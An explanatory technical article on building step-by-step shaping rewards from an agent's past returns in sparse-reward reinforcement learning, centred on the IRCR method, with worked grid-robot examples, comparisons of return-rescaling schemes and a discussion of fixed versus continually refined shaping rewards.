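# Building shaping rewards from an agent's own past returns in sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and judging when to trust them

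## Sparse rewards, credit assignment and reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, the environment responds, and now and then it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. This works best when rewards are frequent, but in many tasks they are rare. For example, a chemist measures the yield of a synthesis only after the last step, and a board game ends in a win or a loss with no score for the moves along the way. One remedy is to turn the scores of the agent's own past attempts into a reward for every step. This takes little computation and can speed up learning a great deal, but it also changes what the agent tries to maximise, so we need to judge when to trust it.

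### A robot that gets its score when it stops

A robot starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid of tiles, and its charging dock is in the opposite corner. It makes ten moves, each one tile up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The first nine moves earn no reward. After the tenth, the robot stops and receives ten points, minus one for each further move it would have needed to reach the dock. It scores 10 if it stops on the dock and 2 if it ends where it began.

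The *state* describes the situation in which the agent chooses an action. For the robot, it is the tile and the number of moves made so far. The state includes the count because a step to the right from a given tile earns nothing on the third move but the whole score on the tenth. The *action* is the move. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and learning means improving the policy. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, or episode, from start to stop.

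The *task reward* is the reward that the environment pays and by which people finally judge the agent. Its sum over a trajectory τ is the *return*:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, and at lower values later rewards count for less, so the choice of γ has large effects when rewards come late. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, used a bigger version of the robot's task, a 50-by-50 grid with episodes of 150 steps and a single reward at the end, equal to minus the distance from the goal. They set γ to 0.9. At the first step, the final reward is therefore multiplied by 0.9¹⁴⁹, which is less than a millionth. An ordinary learner in that grid gets almost no learning signal early in the episode.

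Most methods use *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one, but in practice it has to estimate them from experience. To reuse this experience, many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that they sample at random for training. These algorithms are off-policy, meaning that they improve the current policy with data from older policies.

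### Why late rewards make Q-values hard to estimate

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates an estimate after every step. It compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The target on the right contains another estimate, and while that estimate is wrong, it introduces a systematic error, or bias, into this one.

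Suppose the robot starts with every Q-value at zero, uses no discounting, and scores 6 on its first attempt. The updates for the first nine moves compare zero with zero, so only the value of the last state-action pair changes. On the next attempt, the value of the pair one step earlier can change too, provided the robot passes through the last pair again. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that, in general, a pair i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and the size of that update is αⁱ⁺¹ times the final reward. With α at 0.5, the first update to the value of the robot's opening move is about 0.006.

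They conclude that TD learning needs a number of updates exponential in the delay. Their theorem bounds only the first update, and later updates build on it. For an agent that always follows the same path, they cite an earlier, milder result, in which the number of updates grows somewhat faster than the square of the path's length. The exponential claim applies to agents whose paths vary, as a learning agent's do. Eligibility traces, a standard device that lets one reward update many earlier pairs at once, reduce the problem but don't remove it. The credit that reaches a pair k steps back still shrinks as (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a setting below 1. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a pair a hundred steps back receives about a hundred-thousandth of the signal.

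Monte Carlo learning avoids this bias by waiting for the end of the episode and averaging the returns that actually followed each state-action pair. These averages are noisy because each return also depends on everything that happens between the action and the score. If the robot moves at random, with all four directions equally likely, opening with a step towards the dock rather than a bump into the wall raises the expected score by about 0.3 points. The score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, because nine more random moves follow. Even in this ten-move task with one small floor, the robot would need about 275 attempts with each opening before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error.

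Arjona-Medina and colleagues also found that randomness in a late reward adds to the variance of every earlier state from which the agent can reach it. As the delay grows, the number of affected states grows exponentially at first, because each state has several predecessors, and then linearly once the noise has reached nearly every state.

N-step returns and λ-returns both mix the two methods. An n-step return adds up n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate, and a λ-return is a weighted average of n-step returns of different lengths. Gangwani and colleagues tried both with soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, on simulated walking robots that received their entire reward at the last step. Neither solved the tasks at any value of n or λ they tried. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, soft actor-critic averaged 626 points with 10-step returns and 566 with λ-returns.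 TD3, a similar algorithm, reached 2,981 when it received a reward at every step.

A NeurIPS referee for *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) pointed out, in a review published with the paper, that giving the accumulated reward at the end, as these experiments do, makes the reward depend on information missing from the state. An algorithm that assumes a complete state may then fail for that reason as well as because of the delay. The referee proposed adding the running total of rewards to the state, which would separate the two causes. The small robot avoids part of this problem only because its state includes the move count.

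### When no informative score arrives

So far, the agent has always received a score but has struggled to trace its cause. The problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome is called *credit assignment*. The robot's score is an *episodic reward*, which comes only at the end of an episode but is informative every time. For example, a robot that stops three moves short of the dock scores higher than one that stops five moves short.

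Now suppose the robot gets 1 point if it stops on the dock and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, which is zero at almost every step and, here, over most whole trajectories too. A robot that moves at random ends on the dock in about one attempt in 266, so after a hundred attempts the odds are better than two to one that every return is still zero. Until the robot has succeeded once, it has no success to trace back to the actions that caused it. Finding that first success is the problem of *exploration*.

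People often run the two together, partly because "sparse" and "delayed" serve as near-synonyms in the literature. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart. With delayed rewards, actions may affect outcomes all the time, only late. With sparse rewards, the outcome stays the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. The survey gives this a measure, which it takes from earlier work. A task is ε-information-sparse if

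max over π of E[ D( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ] ≤ ε

where Z is the return and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In words: under any policy, learning which action the agent took changes the forecast of the return by at most ε on average. Because the definition takes the most informative policy, it describes the task and not the agent. A beginner can be completely in the dark in a task that would teach a better policy a good deal.

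The survey's example is a room where the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent must first explore until it completes this whole sequence once, by luck or by design. It must then solve the credit assignment problem, which means learning that picking up the key contributed to the reward and that the hundreds of idle steps between key and door did not.

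Past returns can help with credit assignment, but they carry no information for exploration as long as they are all equal. If every trajectory returned 0, then the average return of the trajectories through any state-action pair is also 0, however the average is weighted, so no pair stands out. The agent could still count where it has been and go somewhere new, but it would then be using its visits rather than its returns.

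Sparse rewards also arise in training language models with GRPO, a common method for reasoning problems. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and GRPO credits each attempt with its score minus the group's average. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) states this as a theorem about the gradient, which drives the model's update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems on which nearly every attempt fails the "dead zone", and notes that more sampling cannot produce a signal when the probability of success is exactly zero. The zone can be large, since plain GRPO found at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts on only about 35% of that paper's hard problems. *Train Less, Learn More* also reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct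 attempt and the model's relative performance. However, a poorer model will fail completely on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests.

Researchers have not settled whether learning slows more when few actions earn reward or when the reward depends on many steps. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) studied a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. They could narrow the rewarded region, so that fewer actions earned reward, or lengthen the series, so that the reward depended on more steps. With a narrow region, learning time grew exponentially with both the square of the agent's initial distance from the target and the number of spatial dimensions.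 Lengthening the series did not affect this slowdown, but it added a comparatively short later phase in which an agent that already hit the target straightened its path.

This analysis measures something different from the theorems in *RUDDER*, which it seems to contradict. Vastola and Rajan follow the average update, so they leave out the sampling noise that makes late rewards hard for Monte Carlo learning. Their model also gives every time step its own parameters, which they call unrealistic. It still supports the claim that rare rewards can severely hinder learning even without noise.

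In practice, exploration and credit assignment are harder to separate once the agent starts to succeed occasionally. Pignatelli and colleagues list as an open question how high the success rate must be before a credit-assignment method can start to converge on a good policy. Another NeurIPS referee suggested a cleaner test, which is to give two methods the same fixed batch of trajectories and see which learns faster, so that exploration can't affect the result. Gangwani and colleagues, whose method is the simplest way of turning past returns into step rewards, describe their own setting as a credit-assignment problem because the agent gets a signal at the end of every episode.

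### Adding, replacing and redistributing

Papers use the term *shaping reward* loosely for any auxiliary reward that an agent receives step by step during training. These rewards relate to the task reward in different ways, and the relation determines which guarantees hold. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies them by this relation. The classification is the review's own and not standard usage, but it is useful.

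Shaping in the strict sense keeps the task reward r and adds an extra term F, so the agent trains on r + F. The robot might get a small bonus for each step towards the dock and would still get its score at the end. For extra terms of a certain form, theorems guarantee that the best policy for r + F is also a best policy for r alone.

*Replacing* the task reward means that the robot learns only from a substitute, while people still judge it by its score. The theorems about added rewards do not cover this case, so a guarantee would need a separate argument relating the substitute to the original task.

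*Redistributing* a trajectory's return changes when the agent receives it but not the total. If the robot scores 6, each of its ten moves might get 0.6. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that such a redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, even when it credits the wrong steps. The rewards in each trajectory still add up to the original return, so every policy keeps its expected return. Their argument assumes no discounting, since with discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step would change its value.

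The *guidance reward* of Gangwani and colleagues is the average return of the past trajectories that contained a given state-action pair. They describe it as uniform credit, an equal share of the return for every step. But because it averages across trajectories, the step rewards in a trajectory may not add up to its return, so it is not a strict redistribution. For example, if two ten-move attempts by the robot score 6 and 10 and share only their opening move, equal shares are 0.6 and 1.0 per move, and the shared opening gets the average, 0.8. The step rewards then add up to 6.2 for the first attempt and 9.8 for the second. The better attempt still has the higher total here, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

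The guidance reward therefore replaces the task reward, and neither the theorems for added rewards nor the one for redistributed returns applies to it as it stands. Gangwani and colleagues concede that a poor choice of past trajectories could lead the agent to behaviour that the task reward does not encourage.

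## Computing step rewards from the returns of past trajectories

Gangwani and colleagues call their method Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). The agent rescales its past returns to lie between 0 and 1, computes the guidance rewards as averages of the rescaled returns, and updates them as new trajectories arrive. It then learns from the guidance rewards with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. The method needs no extra neural network. Most of its practical difficulties come from the rescaling.

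### Where the average comes from

The usual objective is to find the policy π whose trajectories have the highest expected return. IRCR starts from a smoothed version of this objective, which values a trajectory τ̂ by the average return of related trajectories instead of by its own return:

J(π) = E[ R(τ̂) ], with τ̂ drawn from π

J_smooth(π) = E[ R(τ) ], with τ̂ drawn from π and then τ drawn from M(τ̂)

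M(τ̂) is a probability distribution that determines which trajectories count as related to τ̂, and how much. If it puts all its weight on τ̂, the two objectives are the same. The idea comes from evolution strategies, which improve a policy by randomly changing its parameters and comparing total returns. These methods average over nearby parameters and are unaffected by when in the episode a reward arrives, but they ignore the individual steps and so need a lot of data. Gangwani and colleagues wanted an objective that is also unaffected by reward delay but that step-by-step algorithms can use.

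They take the related trajectories from a behaviour policy β, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the past data. Drawing from M(τ̂) takes two stages. First pick a step t of τ̂ with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that early steps are more likely. Then draw one of β's trajectories that contains the same state-action pair as step t. Putting this into the smoothed objective and dropping the constant factor 1 − γ gives

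J_smooth(π) = E[ r_g(s₀, a₀) + γ r_g(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_g(s₂, a₂) + … ], with the pairs taken from τ̂

r_g(s, a) = E[ R(τ) ], with τ drawn from those trajectories of β that contain (s, a)

The first line is an ordinary discounted objective in which the guidance reward r_g replaces the task reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

The dropped constant, 1 − γ, is why Gangwani and colleagues speak of uniform credit. An agent with discount factor γ effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so (1 − γ)R(τ) gives each of those steps an equal share of the return. At γ = 0.9 the share is one tenth, so a robot that scores 6 in ten moves gets 0.6 per move. Without the constant, it gets 6 per move. Dropping the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

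The derivation shows what IRCR maximises, but not that a policy with a high smoothed objective also has a high return. A different choice of M would also have led to a different reward. One NeurIPS referee of the paper by Gangwani and colleagues found it unclear what the mathematical interpretation was good for without an analysis of how the smoothed objective relates to return.

In the small robot's task, the only reward comes at the end and the state includes the move count. Without discounting, r_g(s, a) is therefore exactly the Q-value of the behaviour policy β, since both are the average final score of β's attempts that pass through (s, a). IRCR uses this Q-value as a reward and learns new Q-values from it, so the agent looks for whole routes made of state-action pairs that went well for β.

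When rewards also arrive along the way, r_g differs from the Q-value because it counts rewards from the whole trajectory, not only those from (s, a) onwards. If the robot collected a 5-point bonus on its second move and then wandered about, every wandering move would get credit for the bonus. Another referee raised this problem and suggested counting only the rewards that follow the pair. The referee who had questioned the mathematical interpretation compared IRCR to an eligibility trace with λ = 1, which passes the final reward back to every visited pair at full strength.

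### Estimating it from data

The agent can't compute the expectation exactly, so it averages over a set Γ of trajectories that it has already seen:

r_g(s, a) ≈ (1 / N(s, a)) × the sum of R(τ) over all τ in Γ that contain (s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of trajectories in Γ that contain (s, a). In their appendix, Gangwani and colleagues derive this Monte Carlo estimate from the smoothed objective. The exact formula divides by the probability that a trajectory of β contains (s, a). With N sampled trajectories, the estimate of that probability is N(s, a)/N, and its N cancels the N in the overall average. Gangwani and colleagues set r_g to 0 for pairs that occur in no trajectory.

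The estimate can be very noisy. A pair that occurs in only one trajectory gets that trajectory's return. If the robot moves at random and has tried an opening move nine times, the average for that move has a standard error of almost 0.6 points, about twice the advantage of a good opening over a bad one.

The appendix also works through a small example. An agent starts in state s₁ and chooses a₁ or a₂. Either action leads to s₂, where the agent chooses a₃ or a₄, and the episode ends. Of the four possible trajectories, the one with a₁ and then a₄ returns 3, and the other three return 1. If β produces all four equally often, the guidance rewards are as follows.

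| Pair | Returns of the trajectories that contain it | Guidance reward | Rescaled to between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| s₁, a₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s₂, a₃ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s₂, a₄ | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from subtracting the lowest return, 1, and dividing by the range, 2. An agent that maximises either set of rewards correctly picks a₁ and then a₄.

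As with the robot's two attempts, however, the averages don't conserve each trajectory's return. The trajectory worth 3 contains two pairs with a guidance reward of 2, so with equal shares its credit is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. Two of the trajectories worth 1 share a step with it, and each gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The total over all four is still 6, but one point has moved from the best trajectory to the two that share a step with it. *RREDCoT* (2026), a method for redistributing rewards within a language model's reasoning, requires each episode to keep its original return.

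In this example, no fixed set of rewards for the pairs could meet that condition. Replacing a₃ with a₄ adds two points to the return after a₁ and nothing after a₂, but s₂ is the same in both cases, so a single reward for a₄ can't be right for both. IRCR's reward for a₄ averages over the two cases.

The rewards also depend on how often β produces each trajectory. In a second version of the example, each trajectory's probability is proportional to e to the power of its return, so the best one has a probability of about 0.7 and the others about 0.1 each. The average for (s₂, a₄) now weights the return of 3 by 7/8 and the return of 1 by 1/8, which gives 2.75. The pair (s₁, a₁) also gets 2.75, and the other two pairs stay at 1. The difference between good and bad actions has grown from 1 point to 1.75, although the task is the same. An agent's own history would contain the trajectories in proportions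 of exactly 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 if 40% of them came from an early policy that acted at random and 60% from a later one that always took the best route.

### The algorithm with a table

For tasks with few states and actions, Gangwani and colleagues build IRCR into tabular Q-learning, which stores one Q-value for each pair. It works like this:

1. Before training, set every Q(s, a) to 0. Set the highest return so far, R_max, to minus infinity and the lowest, R_min, to plus infinity. Give every pair an empty list B(s, a).
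2. At the start of each episode, set the running total R_e to 0 and start an empty set of visited pairs.
3. At each step, choose the action with the highest Q-value or, with probability ε, a random one. Observe the task reward r and the next state s′. Add r to R_e and the pair (s, a) to the set.
4. Look up the guidance reward r_g(s, a). If B(s, a) is empty, it is 0. Otherwise it is the average of (R_i − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) over the returns R_i in the list.
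5. Update the Q-value: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r_g(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over the next actions a′.
6. When the episode ends, append R_e to the list of every pair in the set. Then update R_max and R_min.

Ordinary Q-learning has r in step 5 where IRCR has r_g. Everything else is bookkeeping.

The small robot's two attempts from the earlier example score 6 and then 10, and share only their opening move. During the first attempt all lists are empty, so no Q-value changes. On the second attempt the robot repeats the opening move, whose list now contains a 6. R_max and R_min are also both 6, so step 4 divides zero by zero. The published algorithm has no rule for this, so we assume the program returns 0. After the second attempt, the opening move has a guidance reward of 0.5, the other nine moves of the second attempt have 1, and the other nine of the first have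 0.

If the robot follows the better route again, the Q-values of all ten moves rise during this third attempt, because the final score no longer has to propagate back through the episode one state-action pair at a time. With the task reward alone, at most the last three could have changed by then.

The program can keep a running sum and a count for each pair instead of storing the lists. This works because rescaling is linear, so the average of the rescaled returns equals the rescaled average. Step 3 collects the pairs in a set, so a trajectory counts only once for a pair, even if the agent visited that pair several times.

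The algorithm also departs from the derivation by making R_e a plain sum, whereas R(τ) is a discounted return. If all episodes have the same length and the reward comes only at the end, discounting would multiply every return by the same number, and the rescaling would cancel it. In the 50-by-50 grid, this removes the factor of 0.9¹⁴⁹ that makes the final reward negligible at the first step. If episodes differ in length, the plain and discounted sums can rank them differently.

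### The version for neural networks

A table is no use for a walking robot with continuous joint angles, because the robot almost never visits exactly the same pair twice. For such tasks Gangwani and colleagues build IRCR into soft actor-critic, which trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose actions. At the end of an episode, the program puts each transition into the replay buffer as (s, a, s′, R_e), with the return of the whole episode where the step's own reward would normally go. It then updates R_max and R_min. When it later samples the transition for training, it computes

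r_g = (R_e − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

and uses this as the reward in the critic's usual update. The actor's update stays the same.

Each of these rewards comes from one trajectory, so two transitions from almost the same state-action pair may have rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The critic averages them because it minimises squared error, which is smallest at their mean, 0.5.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, proved a related result for a network that must reconstruct the return of a T-step trajectory from any single step, by predicting that step's reward and multiplying it by T. If all trajectories have the same length and the network can represent any function, its best prediction for a state-action pair is the average return of the trajectories containing that pair, divided by T. This is the guidance reward, apart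 from the factor of 1/T.

If trajectories differ in length, the longer ones get more weight. Suppose a state-action pair occurs in a 10-step and a 100-step trajectory, both with a return of 10. Dividing each return equally among its steps would give 1.0 and 0.1 per step, but the network's best prediction is about 0.11. IRCR's critic doesn't have this bias, because IRCR never divides a return by episode length.

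The theorem supports replacing the table with regression, but it doesn't fully cover IRCR. The critic has to learn the reward while also estimating the next state's value, which keeps changing. In a continuous task, it must also average over nearby state-action pairs instead of identical ones, and how widely it averages depends on the network. Gangwani and colleagues argue that this works in practice because deep networks generalise well close to their training data. If the critic memorised its transitions, the reward it learned for each step would depend on the luck of a single episode.

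The buffer also changes what the average contains. It holds one entry per visit, so a trajectory that stays in one place counts more often there than it would in the table. Its size is limited, and in the experiments with soft actor-critic it held only the latest 300,000 transitions, or 300 episodes of 1,000 steps. Gangwani and colleagues added a small second buffer for the ten episodes with the highest returns so far. In a multi-agent task with TD3, they kept the best 100 episodes alongside 50,000 recent transitions.

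This second store keeps rare successes from dropping out of the buffer, and it also raises the average for every pair in those episodes. Where outcomes depend partly on luck, a lucky episode stays until enough better ones displace it. The algorithms in the comparison had the same store, so it can't by itself explain IRCR's advantage over them.

### What the rescaling does

Some rescaling is useful because returns can differ by many orders of magnitude. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found such differences in 57 Atari games, both between games and between early and late training in the same game. Gangwani and colleagues argue that only the relative sizes of the guidance rewards matter. This is right if R_min and R_max are fixed and episodes have a fixed length, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number then doesn't change which policy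 is best. (If episodes can end early, a constant in every step's reward also affects how long the agent wants to continue.) But in IRCR, R_min and R_max come from the agent's experience and change with it.

The returns in the buffer are all equal at the start, so the formula is undefined. In the neural-network version, training begins right after the first episode, when the buffer contains only one return. In a sparse-reward task, the returns can stay equal for hundreds of episodes. The simplest fix is to set the step reward to 0, which loses nothing because equal returns carry no information. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for groups of answers from a model trained with a variant of GRPO.

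Once two returns differ, the formula stretches the difference to the full range, however small it is. If the first two attempts score 5.00 and 5.01, their steps get rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent learns from what may be pure noise. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) avoid this in Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises in it. They divide returns by their range only if the range is larger than 1. Anyone who borrows this rule has to check that differences below 1 are small for their task.

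A single extreme return can make ordinary returns hard to tell apart. Suppose a robot's ordinary attempts return 1, 2 or 3, and one attempt ends in a crash and returns −97. The range is now 100, so the ordinary returns are rescaled to 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The agent will learn to avoid the crash, but it can barely tell a poor attempt from a good one. IRCR keeps extreme values even after their trajectories have left the buffer, so a crash in the first episode compresses the rewards for the rest of training.

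Hafner and colleagues warn that scaling by the smallest and largest observed returns may cause an agent to settle on an inferior policy. They instead scale by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over time. Suppose a robot crashed once in 100 attempts, for a return of −97, and the other attempts were evenly split between returns of 1, 2 and 3. The distance would be 2. Subtracting the 5th percentile and dividing by this distance would turn the ordinary returns into 0, 0.5 and 1, and the crash into −49. The designer could keep that large penalty or clip it to 0, which would make a crash look no worse than a return of 1.

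A new record return rescales all the old rewards. Suppose returns have ranged from 0 to 4 and an attempt now returns 20. The reward for each step of the previous best trajectory drops from 1 to 0.2. With γ = 0.99, a long route that earned 1 at every step had Q-values near 100, and the correct values are now near 20. Until the critic learns these lower values, the new route, with rewards of 1, may look no better than the old one, although its return is five times as high.

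One way around this is to leave the rewards in their original units and divide the temporal-difference error by an adaptive scale, as Schaul and colleagues do. An IRCR program that did the same would store raw returns, and a new record return would change the size of the learning steps without making the old Q-values wrong.

They also stress that the scale must be updated to include an unusually large reward before the agent learns from it. Both versions of IRCR do this by updating R_max before they use the new return. This order is easier to get wrong in a program with several processes running at once. If the return of 20 reached the critic while R_max was still 4, its steps would get a reward of 5 instead of 1.

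A referee of Gangwani and colleagues' paper wondered why IRCR works at all with a replay buffer full of returns from outdated policies. The shrinking of old rewards may help here. As the record return rises, the rewards for mediocre old trajectories shrink towards 0, so the agent has less reason to repeat them.

### What zero means for an untried action

The table gives a reward of 0 to any pair the agent has never tried. After rescaling, a pair that has occurred only in the worst trajectory also gets 0, so the agent treats untried pairs like the worst ones it has seen. Q-values also start at 0, and no reward is negative. The agent therefore prefers any action with a positive Q-value to an untried one, and tries new actions in that state only when it chooses at random.

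Without the rescaling, the default of 0 for untried actions can encourage exploration instead of discouraging it. In the 50-by-50 grid, the return is minus the final distance from the goal, so 0 is a perfect score. An agent that used raw returns would prefer every untried action to any that had left it short of the goal. The default's effect on exploration therefore depends on where 0 falls in the range of returns.

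The discouragement is limited because the 0 applies only to the step itself. If an untried action leads to a state that the agent already values, the Q-learning update passes some of that value back. A designer can choose another default, such as the average over all trajectories, which treats an untried pair as ordinary, or 1, which encourages the agent to try it. The neural-network version has no explicit default, so the critic's estimate for an untried action depends on how the network extrapolates and may be too high or too low.

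### Other scales

Two common alternatives are to subtract the mean return and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, or to replace each return with a score based on its rank. Chen and colleagues do the latter. They sort N rewards, convert rank k into the fraction (k − 0.5)/N, and look up the point of the standard normal distribution below which that fraction lies. Tied rewards get the same score. For the robot with the crash, the three methods give these results:

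| Return | Lowest-to-highest range | Mean and deviation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −97 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Standardizing the returns doesn't help with the crash, because it is a linear operation like IRCR's own rescaling. The gap between returns of 1 and 3 is still 2% of the gap between the crash and the best attempt. However, an untried pair with a reward of 0 now counts as average instead of worst.

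Sparse rewards can also make the standard deviation very small, which inflates the scores of rare successes. If the robot that gets a point only for stopping on the dock succeeds once in 266 attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.06 and the success scores about 16. Hafner and colleagues report that such near-zero deviations amplify rewards too much and can make training unstable. Chen and colleagues calculate how large the score of a single outlier can become. With 8 rewards, the limit is 2.65 for mean-and-deviation scaling and 1.53 for ranks. With 256 rewards, the limits are 15.97 and 2.89. These limits follow from the formulas alone, so they apply to robots as well as language models.

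Ranks spread the ordinary returns evenly and change only slightly when a new record arrives, but they discard the size of the differences, which can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose one action leads to a return of 3 nine times out of ten and to the crash otherwise, while another always leads to a return of 1. The risky action has an average return of −7. With the rank scores in the table, however, it averages 0.92 and the safe action −0.32, so an agent trained on ranks would choose the risky action. A linear scale can't cause this reversal, because it preserves the order of average returns. This is a strong reason to prefer a linear scale with robust limits when the expected return matters. Ranks make more sense when only the order of the scores matters.

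In one variant, for an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean, Gangwani and colleagues use a nonlinear scale. The reward is the logarithm of r_g, with a small constant added at 0. They point out that the logarithm preserves the order of the guidance rewards, but this holds for single steps and not for sums over several steps, which the agent maximises. Without discounting, two steps worth 0.5 each and two steps worth 0.9 and 0.1 both add up to 1. After taking logarithms, the totals are about −1.4 and −2.4, so the agent prefers the even pair.

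## Fixing the shaping reward before training or refining it during training

IRCR recomputes its guidance rewards after every episode, but the averaging formula works equally well on a fixed set of trajectories. A designer could collect trajectories with an exploratory policy, compute the rewards once, and then train a new policy with those rewards. Gangwani and colleagues describe this option but reject it. Their reasons are good, but refining the reward during training also has a weakness, because the agent's behaviour determines which errors in the reward it discovers.

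### Computing the reward once

With a stationary shaping reward, each state-action pair has the same reward throughout training, so standard reinforcement-learning theory applies. For example, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for that reward if it keeps visiting every pair and lowers its learning rate suitably. The designer can also inspect the reward before training and give it to several agents, which makes runs easier to compare. Building the reward first requires episodes of data collection, though an off-policy learner can partly offset this by starting training with those episodes in its replay buffer.

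The best policy for a fixed reward is only useful if the data cover the situations a good policy would reach. Gangwani and colleagues point out that it is hard to design an exploratory policy with enough coverage in a high-dimensional task. Coverage is already a problem for the small robot with ten moves. A robot that heads straight for the dock is on it after eight moves every time, but one that moves at random is there after eight moves in only about one attempt in 940, and it would need about 7,800 attempts on average to try all four moves there at least once.

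In the 50-by-50 grid, a random walk of 150 steps typically ends about a dozen tiles from its start. State-action pairs that the random policy never reached would have a guidance reward of 0, so an agent trained on the fixed reward would have little reason to go further than that policy did.

The guidance reward can mislead even with unlimited data, because it measures the returns of the policy that collected the data. Suppose a robot chooses between a bridge and a detour, then makes five more moves. Crossing the bridge returns 10, and the detour always returns 3. At each move on the bridge, one of four actions is safe and the others end the attempt with a return of 0. A robot acting at random almost always falls, so the exact guidance rewards for the five safe moves are about 0.04, 0.16, 0.63, 2.5 and 10. Including the choice of route, the guidance rewards add up to about 13.3 for the bridge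 and 18 for the detour, so an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will take the detour despite its lower return.

### An error from mixing two policies

This constructed example has two steps, like the one in the previous section, but its actions add different amounts to the return. The first action adds 0 (a₁) or 2 (a₂), and the second adds 1 (a₃) or 0 (a₄). The best sequence is a₂ then a₃, for a return of 3. The state before the second action does not show which first action the agent took. The data come from two old policies, one that nearly always chose a₁ then a₃ and one that nearly always chose a₂ then a₄.

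| Actions | Return | Episodes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₃ | 1 | 9 |
| a₂, a₄ | 2 | 9 |
| a₁, a₄ | 0 | 1 |
| a₂, a₃ | 3 | 1 |

The guidance reward for a₃ is (9 × 1 + 3)/10 = 1.2, and for a₄ it is (9 × 2 + 0)/10 = 1.8. For the first step, a₁ gets 0.9 and a₂ gets 2.1. An agent trained on these fixed rewards learns to take a₂ and then a₄, for a return of 2, and never learns the best pair. a₄ gets the higher reward because it usually followed a₂, which had already earned two points.

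Now suppose the agent recomputes the rewards from all its experience. It always chooses a₂ first, then a₃ in a tenth of its episodes and a₄ in the rest. After 100 more episodes, the data contain ten more returns of 3 for a₃ and ninety more returns of 2 for a₄. The averages are now 42/20 = 2.10 for a₃ and 198/100 = 1.98 for a₄, so a₃ correctly ranks above a₄.

| Data behind the reward | Guidance for a₃ | Guidance for a₄ |
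|---|---|---|
| The original 20 episodes | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 50 more, a₃ in a tenth of them | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| 100 more, a₃ in a tenth of them | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| 100 more, a₃ in none of them | 1.20 | 1.98 |
| One uniformly random policy | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The agent needs about eight trials of a₃ after a₂ to correct the error, which takes about 76 episodes at an exploration rate of one in ten and about 800 at one in a hundred. Without exploration, it never corrects the error. Each new episode of a₂ and a₄ then adds another return of 2 to the average for a₄, and the gap between the two actions grows from 0.6 towards 0.8. Refinement creates this feedback loop because the shaping reward influences the agent's actions, which determine the data for the next reward.

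Data from one uniformly random policy would have given the right order at once. When any single policy, uniformly random or not, chooses its second action from the current state alone, that choice is independent of the first action's reward, so earlier rewards raise the averages for a₃ and a₄ equally. In a mixture of policies, the first action is evidence of which policy was acting, and therefore of which second action will follow. IRCR always learns from such a mixture because its data come from all the agent's past policies. A designer who collects a fixed data set with one exploratory policy avoids this particular error.

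Two other changes would avoid it here. Counting only the rewards that follow an action, as a referee of Gangwani and colleagues' paper suggested, would give a₃ exactly 1 and a₄ exactly 0. But this fails if the environment gives the whole return as a single reward at the end, because that reward follows every action. Recording the first action in the state would work in both cases, but there would be more pairs to estimate.

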